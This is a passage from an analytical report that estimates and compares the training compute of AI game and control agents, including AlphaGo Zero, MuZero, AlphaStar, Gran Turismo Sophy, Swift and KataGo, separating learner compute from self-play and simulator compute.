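Older comparisons use the larger figure for AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero would make the ratio about 480. Both ratios are arithmetically correct, but combining a number from a 2022 paper with one from the current table would make the comparison meaningless.

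### Which count answers the question

There is a case for the smaller number, because learner compute is a sensible measure of how much work it takes to absorb a given set of examples. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and nobody adds the effort of writing it to the training compute. Self-play games could be treated the same way, as a dataset that a computer generated. Learning can be separated from playing. Silver and colleagues did this when they trained four other networks on a fixed set of games that AlphaGo Zero had already produced, to compare designs.

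A figure that leaves out self-play is a poor measure of the compute needed to obtain an agent like AlphaGo Zero. The games did not exist beforehand, and human games were not an adequate substitute. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on records of human play. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught player learned from a search that produced better moves than the network did alone, and this search used nearly all of the compute. A developer who uses this method and starts with only the rules of Go needs that compute. The claim that developers reached strong agency with modest compute is about the compute they needed, so it should be tested against the 3.2 × 10^23 figure, which includes self-play.

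Contemporary cost estimates also fit the larger count better. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million, including experiments before the run, and quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the hardware had cost as much as $35 million, though other projects used it too. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* also estimated about $35 million, for replicating the paper's experiments at rental prices. Rahman and colleagues equate 10^23 FLOP with hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at 2023 prices. At that rate, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP would cost a few thousand dollars. Even with much more expensive chips in 2017, a job of that size would not have required millions of dollars of self-play hardware.

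AlphaGo Zero's training compute was not modest for its time, even without counting self-play. Its parameter updates took 7.5 petaflop/s-days, about 84 times as much as the largest result that OpenAI listed as modest, and its self-play took around 3,700 petaflop/s-days.

### MuZero and planning with a learned model

AlphaGo Zero's search needs the rules of Go. When a simulation follows a move, a short piece of code computes the resulting position. An agent playing an Atari game has no such code unless it is allowed to copy the emulator and run it forward. MuZero replaces the rules with a model learned from play.

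MuZero, which DeepMind described in a 2019 paper, has three functions, all of them neural networks. The representation function converts what the agent has observed, such as recent screen images, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state. The tree search works much as it does in AlphaGo Zero, but it looks ahead by moving from one hidden state to the next, and the program interacts with the real game only when it carries out the chosen action.

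During training, the learner takes a recorded position, applies the dynamics function five times in a row with the actions that the agent took, and compares the predictions at each step with the recorded rewards, later results and search probabilities. The model only has to predict the quantities that the search uses accurately, so its hidden state does not have to reproduce the screen or the board.

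This increases the compute needed for learning. Each training example takes about six passes through large networks, one to form the hidden state and five to move it forward, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed one. Search compute changes less, because each simulation still takes about one pass, though that pass now predicts the next state as well as evaluating it.

MuZero is also many agents, which DeepMind trained separately on chess, shogi, Go and each of 57 Atari games. All runs used third-generation TPUs. Each Atari run used 8 TPUs for training and 32 for self-play, while each board game run used 16 for training and 1,000 for self-play. The board games needed so many more because MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in them, compared with 50 in Atari.

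Epoch AI's table has one entry for MuZero, 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, and does not specify the run. The paper's figures for Atari, where training took 12 hours per game, reproduce the number exactly:

8 TPUs × 43,200 seconds × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 33% ≈ 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The speed is what Google advertised for a board of four third-generation chips. Counting operations gives nearly the same answer. The published layer sizes imply that forming a hidden state in Atari takes about 10^10 FLOP and each step forward takes about 1.4 × 10^9. The updates therefore take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, given 1 million batches of 1,024 examples, five steps forward per example and the factor of 3. Epoch AI's entry is thus best read as the learner compute for a single Atari game.

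Self-play on that game adds several times as much compute. Four times as many TPUs were used for self-play as for learning, which adds 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if all ran at the same utilization. An estimate based on the 20 billion frames of play, with one decision every four frames, gives about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The total for one game is then between 2 × 10^20 and 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and all 57 games would take between 1 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

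For the board games, neither DeepMind's paper nor Epoch AI's table gives a total. Go is the largest of the three because of its board. MuZero's networks have 16 residual blocks for Go, so a pass takes about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP, and the learner processed 1 million batches of 2,048 positions:

1 million × 2,048 × 6 passes × 3 × 1.4 × 10^10 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

Self-play compute can be estimated from the compute used for learning in two ways. Self-play used 62 times as many TPUs as learning, which suggests about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP if both sets of TPUs were equally utilized. Alternatively, choosing a move takes 800 passes, and learning from it takes the equivalent of 18. If the learner used each position about once, as in AlphaGo Zero, self-play took 44 times as much compute as learning, or 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The two results are close, though each depends on its assumption about utilization or data reuse.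 A total of 2 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP should be accurate to within a factor of a few.

Training MuZero to play Go thus took roughly 500 times as much compute as Epoch AI lists in its entry for "MuZero". Part of the gap is because Go is a bigger task, with a larger board and deeper search. The rest is because the entry leaves out self-play.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has three playable races with different units, and a player sees only the parts of the map near their own forces. Some strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies indefinitely, forgetting how to beat an old one while it learns to beat a new one.

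DeepMind dealt with this by first training a network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by relatively strong players. This gave the agent a range of sensible openings and tactics that it would have been very unlikely to find by random play. DeepMind then used the network as the starting point for reinforcement learning in what it called a league.

Twelve agents trained in the league at the same time. Three were main agents, one for each race, which played against themselves and stored copies of past opponents, with more games against those they tended to lose to. Three main exploiters, one per race, played only against the main agents and were trained to exploit their weaknesses. Six league exploiters, two per race, were trained to find strategies that the whole league handled badly. The program periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent and added it to the pool of opponents.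 It also reset exploiters to the network trained by imitation, so that they would find new weaknesses instead of getting better at exploiting an old one.

An exploiter's purpose was to find a flaw that the main agents then had to fix, so it did not need to be a good all-round player. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters. If the twelve used equal hardware, three-quarters of the compute went into agents that DeepMind did not intend to enter in matches.

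One estimate of AlphaStar's training compute is many times too high because it counts every stored copy in the league as though it had trained for the whole period. In January 2019, DeepMind described an earlier version that ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and a chart showed about 600 agents by the end. The estimate multiplied these numbers and arrived at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. When a reader raised the discrepancy in the comments on alexlyzhov (2021), *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov replied that most of the 600 were probably frozen copies that served as opponents and no longer learned. The league in the published paper had around 900 such policies but only 12 agents in training.

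### TPU chips and TPU boards

According to the AlphaStar paper, as a reader quotes it in the same discussion, each of the 12 agents trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. From this, alexlyzhov calculated:

12 × 32 × 44 days × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 33% ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Robi Rahman, lead author of *Tracking large-scale AI models*, later objected in the comments that the calculation had mixed up chips and boards and that the right figure was 6 × 10^22. Epoch AI's table now gives 1.1 × 10^23, about the geometric mean of his figure and the earlier one.

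"TPU" can mean a single chip or a board that holds four of them. Google's early figure for a board's peak speed is about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs from Epoch AI's data, uses 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s for a single chip in its entry for Google's chatbot Meena. It also assigns two processor cores to each chip, which makes eight per board. alexlyzhov assumed four cores per board in his estimate for Meena, which doubled the result, so Rahman had reason to suspect a confusion. The AlphaStar estimate, however, depends only on whether DeepMind meant chips or boards by "32 TPUs", and the number of cores doesn't affect it.

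| Reading of the hardware | Chips | Output at full speed for 44 days (FLOP) | At 33% utilisation (FLOP) | Utilisation needed for 1.1 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chips per agent | 384 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 61% |
| 32 boards per agent | 1,536 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 15% |

Every row of the table uses a chip speed of 1.23 × 10^14. If the last row instead used Google's slightly lower figure for a board, its estimate at 33% would be 2.0 × 10^23, the same as alexlyzhov's.

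If the 32 TPUs were chips, alexlyzhov's total exceeds what they could have done at full speed. Epoch AI's total would require 61% utilisation. Epoch AI's estimation guide cites about that level as a recent achievement for large language models, and the AlphaStar league, which had to play StarCraft while it learned, is unlikely to have matched it in 2019.

The AlphaStar paper's description of its infrastructure suggests that "TPU" refers to a board. For each agent, 16 TPU devices with eight cores each computed actions, and a learner with 128 cores updated the parameters, for a total of 256 cores, or 32 eight-core devices. An eight-core device is a board of four chips. So alexlyzhov had the hardware right, and Rahman should not have divided by four, although the correction was reasonable based on the quoted sentence alone.

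The same description splits the hardware evenly between choosing actions and learning. Half of 1,536 chips is 768, and at 30% utilisation they would have performed

768 × 1.23 × 10^14 × 3.8 million seconds × 30% ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

This equals Epoch AI's figure. It is unclear whether Epoch AI calculated it the same way, since its table lists the hardware as 384 units, but the figure is a sound estimate of learner compute. Epoch AI's estimate for AlphaStar was presumably lower in 2024, when Rahman and colleagues wrote that no game-playing system after the two Go programs exceeded 10^23 FLOP. The estimate for AlphaStar is now above that threshold, and the one for AlphaGo Zero is far below it.

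Including the compute used to generate experience, AlphaStar's training took an estimated 1.4 to 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The upper figure assumes that the chips choosing actions had the same utilisation as the learners, though theirs was probably lower. The lower figure assumes that the learner used each step once. Since AlphaStar chose actions without a tree search, generating experience would then add a third to the learner's compute, as it does for OpenAI Five. This would put the utilisation of the chips choosing actions at about 10%, in the middle of the range that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning.

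These totals exclude the imitation phase and the compute used to run the game. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once on the equivalent of about 4,200 processor cores, so the whole league used about 50,000 cores to run StarCraft. OpenAI Five used more cores to run Dota 2, but the number was of the same order of magnitude.

### The ranking under each boundary

The table compares the three DeepMind systems with OpenAI Five. It has no total for simulator compute because neither DeepMind nor OpenAI reported one in FLOP.

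| Run | Network evaluations per move | Learner compute (FLOP) | Learner and experience compute (FLOP) | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, whole league | 1 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.4–2.2 × 10^23 | about 50,000 CPU cores |
| OpenAI Five, at the match with OG | 1 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 8.9 × 10^22 | 80,000–172,800 CPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1,600 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^23 | rules of Go, negligible |
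| MuZero, Go | 800 | 5 × 10^20 | 2–3 × 10^22 | rules of Go, negligible |
| MuZero, one Atari game | 50 | 4.8 × 10^19 | 2–5 × 10^20 | Atari emulator, small |

AlphaStar used the most learner compute, about 170 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, which ranks third. When the compute used to generate experience is included, AlphaGo Zero ranks first. Its lead over AlphaStar is too small to rely on, since OpenAI's lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero, 1.6 × 10^23, would put the two about level. It is much more certain that the 170-fold gap disappears, because no plausible error in the number of simulations or in utilisation would restore it.

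For AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, a learner-only figure is a tolerable approximation of the network's total arithmetic. For AlphaGo Zero it leaves out 99.8%.

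## Gran Turismo Sophy and Swift: control agents trained on one graphics processor

Gran Turismo Sophy and Swift each trained on a single graphics processor, while DeepMind and OpenAI used hundreds or thousands of chips to train their strongest game players. One Sophy run took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 20,000 times less than OpenAI Five. The main training run for Swift's control policy took at most about 5 × 10^16 FLOP.

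### How Sophy learned to race

Sophy receives data directly from the game instead of screen images. Ten times a second, it gets the car's speed, acceleration and tyre loads, the positions and velocities of nearby cars, and a set of points marking the next six seconds of track. The policy outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that the reward grows with the distance covered along the track and with places gained. Leaving the track, touching a wall or hitting another car reduces the reward.

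The team developed a learning algorithm called quantile regression soft actor-critic, or QR-SAC. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a second network that predicts how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. Most critics predict only the average reward, but Sophy's predicts 32 numbers that describe the whole range of likely outcomes, from very bad to very good. The range matters because the same move can gain a place or end in a crash, which an average doesn't show. In tests on the Lago Maggiore track, Sophy beat the best human lap time only when its critic predicted the full range.

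The critic learns by comparing its predictions with what happened next. For each of the 32 numbers, the target is

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁶r₇ + γ⁷(Z − α log π)

Here r₁ to r₇ are the rewards over the next seven steps, and Z is the critic's prediction for the car's situation after those steps. The factor γ, set at 0.9896, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. The last term gives the policy a bonus for keeping some randomness in its choices, which is the "soft" part of the name. Critics tend to overestimate future rewards, so the program trains two and computes the target from the one whose prediction has the lower average. It then adjusts the policy towards actions for which the critics predict high rewards.

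QR-SAC can learn from old experience. It stores up to ten million recorded transitions in a replay buffer and draws 1,024 of them at random for each update. OpenAI Five, whose algorithm needed fresh data, used each sample about once.

### Mixed-scenario training

Self-play worked badly for racing. A human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent trained only against copies of itself will then run into the back of the human's car and receive a penalty. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of opponents, including agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers.

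Some skills come up too rarely in ordinary races for Sophy to learn them well. To overtake by slipstreaming, a car has to follow another closely down a long straight, which may happen only a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right, Sophy learns to pass only on the left. A retired competitive player helped the team pick out a few decisive situations on each track. Sophy then practiced many variations of them, and also drove the full track with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby.

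The team trained Sophy on all these scenarios together instead of moving from easy to hard. Even so, Sophy sometimes lost a skill from one stage of training to the next because a random draw from the buffer contained too few examples of it. The team fixed this by storing each scenario in a separate table and drawing a fixed share of every batch from each table. The method reduces wasted practice, but it depends on people knowing which situations matter.

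### Two estimates of Sophy's learner compute

Each experiment used one Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU, or half of a newer A100. A time-trial policy, which drives alone, trained for about 8 days with ten PlayStation 4 consoles supplying experience. A policy for racing in traffic trained for 7 to 12 days with 21 consoles. Epoch AI's table of notable models has no entry for Sophy, so the estimates here are original calculations from these published details.

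A V100 has a peak speed of about 1.57 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, ten days of training gives

1.57 × 10^13 × 864,000 seconds × 30% ≈ 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP

Training a racing policy took an estimated 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP for 7 days to 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP for 12 days. The same calculation for half an A100, which has a lower 32-bit peak, would give 1.8 to 3.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The job was the same on either card, so the difference comes from the guess about utilisation.

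The paper's supplement makes it possible to check this by counting operations. In the October 2021 version of Sophy, the policy and the critics each had four hidden layers of 2,048 units. With an input of roughly 600 to 700 numbers, each network has about 14 million weights, and a forward pass takes about 2.8 × 10^7 FLOP. The usual factor of 3 for learning is much too low here, because every update involves several networks:

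| Part of one update | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|
| Policy chooses an action for the later situation | 1 |
| Slow-moving copies of the two critics evaluate it | 2 |
| Both critics predict and learn | 6 |
| Policy learns, using the critics' ratings | 7 |
| Total | 16 |

An epoch, the unit in which the team measured training, is 6,000 updates. It therefore takes

6,000 × 1,024 × 16 × 2.8 × 10^7 ≈ 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP

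Wurman and colleagues do not say how many epochs the racing policies were trained for, but one of their tests follows the October version from epoch 1,000 to 2,000. A similar number of epochs would put the total between 2.8 × 10^18 and 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which agrees well with the hardware estimate. The guess of 30% utilisation was reasonable because wide layers and large batches keep a GPU busy.

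Experience compute adds very little. Twenty consoles with 20 cars each, making ten decisions a second, would need at most 4.1 billion forward passes in 12 days, or about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, which is about 2% of learner compute. For OpenAI Five the share was about a third. Sophy's share is smaller because its learner does 16 passes' worth of work on each sample and draws each sample several times.

Training time also varied by chance. The team trained 15 time-trial policies on Lago Maggiore that differed only in their random starting points. All of them became faster than the best human, most within 10 days, but the last took 25 days and about 10^19 FLOP.

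Each run also produces a driver for only one combination of car and track. Sophy raced human champions on three tracks, so training the agents that competed took at least three runs, or roughly 10^19 FLOP in total.

Sophy's training compute was modest even for its time. A run used 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 0.05 petaflop/s-days. Four years earlier, OpenAI had listed several results that used modest amounts of compute, and the largest of them used more than Sophy did.

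### The consoles had more capacity than the learner

Gran Turismo runs only on PlayStations and only in real time, as Sony AI explains in *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022). The team collected data faster by running many consoles with 20 cars on each. Ten consoles, one of which was used mostly to test policies during training, produced more than 45,000 hours of driving in about ten days.

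The graphics processor in a PlayStation 4 has a peak speed of 1.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Twenty-one of them could perform 3.9 × 10^13 operations per second, about 2.5 times as many as the V100. Over 7 to 12 days, their combined capacity was 2.3 to 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, several times the learner compute. For a time trial with ten consoles, the consoles' combined peak speed is nearly equal to the V100's.

The simulator's actual compute is unknown, but even if the consoles had run at full capacity, the whole run would have stayed below 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Most of a console's graphics power goes to drawing pictures, which Sophy never used. The physics it did need probably took a small part of the machine's capacity.

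Access to the simulator was much harder to get than the GPU. Sophy drives through an interface that commercial copies of the game do not include. The game's developer, Polyphony Digital, has given that interface to only a few universities and research centres outside Sony.

The team also ran many experiments at once. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that the researchers eventually had more than 1,000 consoles, which they used to explore several ideas in parallel. NVIDIA's *Autonomous AI Outraces Gran Turismo World Champs* quotes the project's website on "hundreds of simultaneous experiments". If 200 learners had run without a break from January 2021, when the training system came online, to the October rematch, they would have used about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the learner compute in OpenAI Five's main run.

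The real total was probably much lower, because 1,000 consoles could supply only about 50 racing runs at a time at the published settings. But 50 learners working steadily over the same months would have completed well over a thousand runs. The single-run figure is therefore a fair estimate of the compute needed to train Sophy with a known recipe, but it greatly understates the compute used to find that recipe. Most published training figures have the same limitation, but the gap is unusually large here because each run was so small.

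The experiments produced thousands of saved policies, and successive versions from the same run differed in how well they overtook or handled tight corners. The team filtered the policies with automated tests and tournaments, and a human committee then chose which ones would race.

### Swift's split between seeing and steering

In Swift, the drone-racing system from *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), one part estimates where the drone is and a separate part uses that estimate to control its flight.

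Swift's perception system uses a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. An algorithm called visual-inertial odometry combines their readings to estimate the drone's movement 100 times a second. Its errors accumulate quickly at racing speed, so a neural network also detects the corners of the racing gates in the camera images. Swift calculates the drone's position from these corners and a map of the course. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, uses these position estimates to correct the accumulated errors.

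Swift's control policy receives 31 numbers. Fifteen give the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the corners of the next gate, and four repeat the previous command. The policy returns four numbers, one for total thrust and three for how fast to rotate about each axis. The network has two layers of 128 units and about 21,000 parameters, compared with 159 million in OpenAI Five.

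This division is the main reason the policy needed so little compute to train. During training, the simulator computes the drone's state directly and passes it to the policy, so the policy doesn't have to learn to recognise gates and the simulator doesn't have to render them. The learning algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization, which OpenAI Five also used. The reward combines progress towards the next gate with a bonus for keeping that gate in the camera's view, since Swift estimates its position better when a gate is visible.

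### From the simulator to a real drone

A policy trained only in simulation flies poorly in the real world. The simulator does not reproduce some of the forces that air exerts on a real drone, and the drone's estimates of its position have errors that vary with the track and the speed. Kaufmann and colleagues dealt with both problems by measuring the errors and adding them to the simulator.

The researchers first trained Swift's policy in the ordinary simulator, then flew the drone on the real track with a motion-capture system, which uses external cameras to locate the drone precisely. Three flights, about 50 seconds in all, gave them a record of what the drone did, what the simulator would have predicted and what Swift's own sensors measured.

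From this record they built two correction models. The first models perception errors, which looked random. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can generate many plausible patterns of drift instead of a single average one. The second models errors in the simulator's physics, which were mostly repeatable. It finds the five most similar moments in the recorded flights and averages their unexplained acceleration. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. In the races, it flew using only onboard sensors.

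The team tested in simulation how much the corrections helped. Swift's method succeeded in every setting, but three alternative methods could not finish a single lap when either the physics or the position estimates became realistic. One of the three was domain randomisation, a common technique that varies the simulator at random so that a policy learns to cope with different conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours Swift, because only Swift had data from real flights. When they gave the other methods the same model of perception errors, those methods improved, but Swift's was still the only one that completed the track reliably.

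A second round of measuring and retraining changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round was enough. But Swift also relied on real flight data beyond those 50 seconds. The basic simulator already included an air-resistance model that the team had fitted to motion-capture data from the same track, as well as a battery model and controller settings taken from flight logs. Real measurements replaced a good deal of computation, and a laboratory without a motion-capture hall could not have copied the method by buying more GPUs.

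### Why Swift's two estimates disagree

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation with one RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming. The card's peak speed is about 3.56 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At half that speed, the run comes to

3.56 × 10^13 × 3,000 seconds × 50% ≈ 5.3 × 10^16 FLOP

This figure matches Epoch AI's entry for Swift to two digits, so Epoch AI very likely calculated it the same way. The figure is about a ninth of the compute used for AlexNet in 2012.

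Counting operations gives a much lower total. Training used a policy and a critic of similar size, with about 43,000 weights between them. One forward pass through both takes 86,000 FLOP, and learning takes three times as much:

100 million × 3 × 86,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP

Proximal Policy Optimization usually goes over each batch of experience several times. With ten passes, the total is 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP. Running the networks to choose actions adds less than 10^13 FLOP. The hardware estimate is therefore about 200 times too high if training used ten passes, and well over 1,000 times too high if it used one.

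The gap arises because the networks are too small to use much of the GPU's capacity. The program simulated 100 drones at once, so the run took a million rounds of about 3 milliseconds each. In one round, the policy's forward passes for all 100 drones take about 4 million operations, which an RTX 3090 at full speed could finish in about a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. Even including the learning, the networks' arithmetic would take less than 1% of the time. The rest was presumably spent simulating the flight, moving data and starting each small task on the GPU.

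If training compute means arithmetic carried out, 5.3 × 10^16 is an upper limit for the main run, and the true figure is probably below 10^15. The higher figure is still useful as a measure of how long Swift occupied a gaming card.

Both estimates leave out the extra training in the corrected simulator. That training used a fifth as many steps as the original training, so at the same speed it would have taken ten more minutes. Including it would raise the hardware estimate to about 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP.

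They also leave out the gate detector. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this network but don't say how long it was trained. Its published layer sizes imply roughly 1 to 3 × 10^9 FLOP per image, so learning from 100,000 images would take 3 to 9 × 10^14 FLOP. That is more than the policy's own arithmetic, even with ten passes, so training the detector may well have taken more computation than training the policy.

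### Racing from camera images

Sony's later racing agents give some idea of what vision adds. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) trained a time-trial policy that receives a 64 × 64 pixel image and readings of the car's own motion. The critic still receives exact track data, but it is used only in training, so the agent can race without that data.

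Based on the published layer sizes, a forward pass of the policy takes about 2.4 × 10^8 FLOP, eight times as many as Sophy's. With batches of 512 and 6,000 updates per epoch, training for 2,000 to 4,000 epochs takes about 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming each update involves the same computations as Sophy's.

In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Their policy uses a recurrent layer to keep track of cars that have left the image. Without that layer, the agent could not overtake any cars. They used a smaller image network but trained for 20,000 epochs. If an epoch was still 6,000 updates, one run took about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, five to eleven times as much as a Sophy racing policy.

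| Agent | Published hardware and time | Hardware estimate (FLOP) | Operation count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophy, racing | one V100 or half an A100, 21 consoles, 7–12 days | 2.8–4.9 × 10^18 | 2.8–5.5 × 10^18 |
| Swift, main policy run | one RTX 3090, 50 minutes | 5.3 × 10^16 | 0.3–2.7 × 10^14 |
| Vision time trial, 2024 | 20 consoles and a trainer | none | 0.8–1.6 × 10^19 |
| Vision racing, 2025 | 20 consoles and a training server | none | 3 × 10^19 |

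Each of the four rows covers learning on a single track. The vision agents' figures also exclude repeated runs. Lee and colleagues trained three policies from different random starts for each of three tracks, and counting all nine would bring the training compute for their main results to nearly 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

### Later versions of Sophy and physical robots

Sophy has since become much more general. According to Sony AI, the version released in November 2023 could drive more than 340 cars on nine tracks, and Sophy can now drive more than 500 cars. Sony AI does not give the training compute for these versions, so the figure for the 2021 agent should not be used for them.

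Sony AI's table-tennis robot, Ace, extends this line of work to the physical world. Like the vision-based racers, it learned in simulation with a critic that had information the policy lacked. Peter Dürr, who led its engineering, credits this setup with teaching the policy to combine input from its sensors and anticipate the ball. In its account, Sony AI describes the method but not the training hardware or time.

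Compute figures are often missing for robots. Epoch AI's table has one for Swift but none for two other robot systems from 2023, Agile Soccer Robot and Robot Parkour. Swift is therefore good evidence that a champion-level control policy can be trained with very little compute, given a fast simulator and a separate perception system, but not of how much compute a typical robot needs.

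## Replications and scaling experiments: how much compute the same skill needs

The compute used to train the first agent to master a game may be more than the game requires. In a replication, someone trains another agent to the same level, often with less compute. OpenAI's Rerun, for example, used a fifth of the learner compute of the original OpenAI Five. In scaling experiments, researchers train many small agents on one game and measure how skill rises with compute.

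### AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by much the same method as AlphaGo Zero. Hernandez and Brown estimate that it reached AlphaGo Zero's level at Go with eight times less compute. They took a 4.4-fold drop in total training compute from OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, then adjusted it because AlphaZero caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

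4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

OpenAI's total for AlphaZero, about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, presumably includes self-play, since its total for AlphaGo Zero does. Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) puts DeepMind's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years. If each chip ran as fast as AlphaGo Zero's self-play seems to have required, 41 TPU-years comes to 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 200 times Epoch AI's figure, which counts only the learner.

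The saving was probably much smaller than eightfold, because OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero is for the 40-day run. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) instead compared AlphaZero at Go with a weaker version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had trained for three days, which AlphaZero beat by 60 games to 40. Self-play in the three-day run took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If AlphaZero matched that version at step 390,000, it would have used 1.2 to 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP to do so, and the saving would be a factor of 1.3 to 2.2.

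Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open-source replication of DeepMind's method, trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that it beat professional players. ELF OpenGo confirmed that another team could make the method work, but that team still needed a large company's hardware.

KataGo, which David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street, overtook ELF OpenGo's final version after 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, or about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's total. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games. Wu attributes the reduction in compute to a collection of changes.

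One of KataGo's changes is to vary how deeply it searches during self-play. Each game has only one result, so the network learns to predict the winner faster from many quick games. But it needs deep searches to learn good moves, and these slow the games down. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move as a compromise. KataGo runs up to 1,000 simulations on about a quarter of turns, chosen at random, and at most 200 on the rest. It learns moves only from the deep searches, but it finishes more games with the same compute.

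Another change helps the program find good moves that its network underrates. KataGo forces a few simulations onto unlikely moves. Unless a move turns out well, KataGo removes those simulations from the training data so that the network doesn't learn to favor bad moves.

KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of each point shows where the error was, which the result alone does not. Wu also had the network predict the opponent's reply, added layers that combine information from the whole board, and began training with a small network that he replaced with larger ones.

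The score and ownership predictions are specific to Go, and even the general techniques may need changes for other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which tested related ideas on limited hardware, warns that the best division of compute for Go may not be the best for chess.

### What the fiftyfold saving counts

Wu's factor of 50 is a ratio of GPU time, which covers both self-play and learning. Wu found about the same ratio in the number of network evaluations, so faster software was not the main cause of the difference.

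Epoch AI lists KataGo at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which looks like learner compute. The run recorded 241 million positions. With the final network, which takes 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP per evaluation, learning from each position once would take

241 million × 3 × 1.7 × 10^10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

and using positions about twice would give Epoch AI's figure.

Self-play took far more compute. For each position it recorded, KataGo ran one deep search and about three quick ones, totaling 900 simulations early in the run and 1,600 later. The networks were smaller for the first week. If the GPUs performed operations at a steady rate, self-play took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 80 times Epoch AI's figure. Each V100 would have needed to run at about a third of its peak half-precision speed, which is plausible. At the same rate per GPU, ELF OpenGo's 74 GPU-years come to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

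KataGo's developers later used much more compute to make it stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports 513 V100-days for the original run and more than 15,000 for the networks available by 2022, which is over half of what ELF OpenGo used. "KataGo" can therefore refer to training runs whose compute differs thirtyfold, and only the original run supports the claim of a fiftyfold reduction in compute.

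### Poker, Stratego and Generals.io

The poker program Pluribus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP, close to the upper limit for Swift's main run. Pluribus had no neural network. It refined a table of strategies by playing against itself on ordinary CPUs, so the figure covers a different kind of computation from the others. The figure excludes the searches that Pluribus ran during play.

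Poker is a favourable case because so little information is hidden. A Texas hold'em player can hold any of 1,326 hands, while the board game Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the methods behind the best poker programs need more computation as hidden information grows, which makes them impractical for Stratego.

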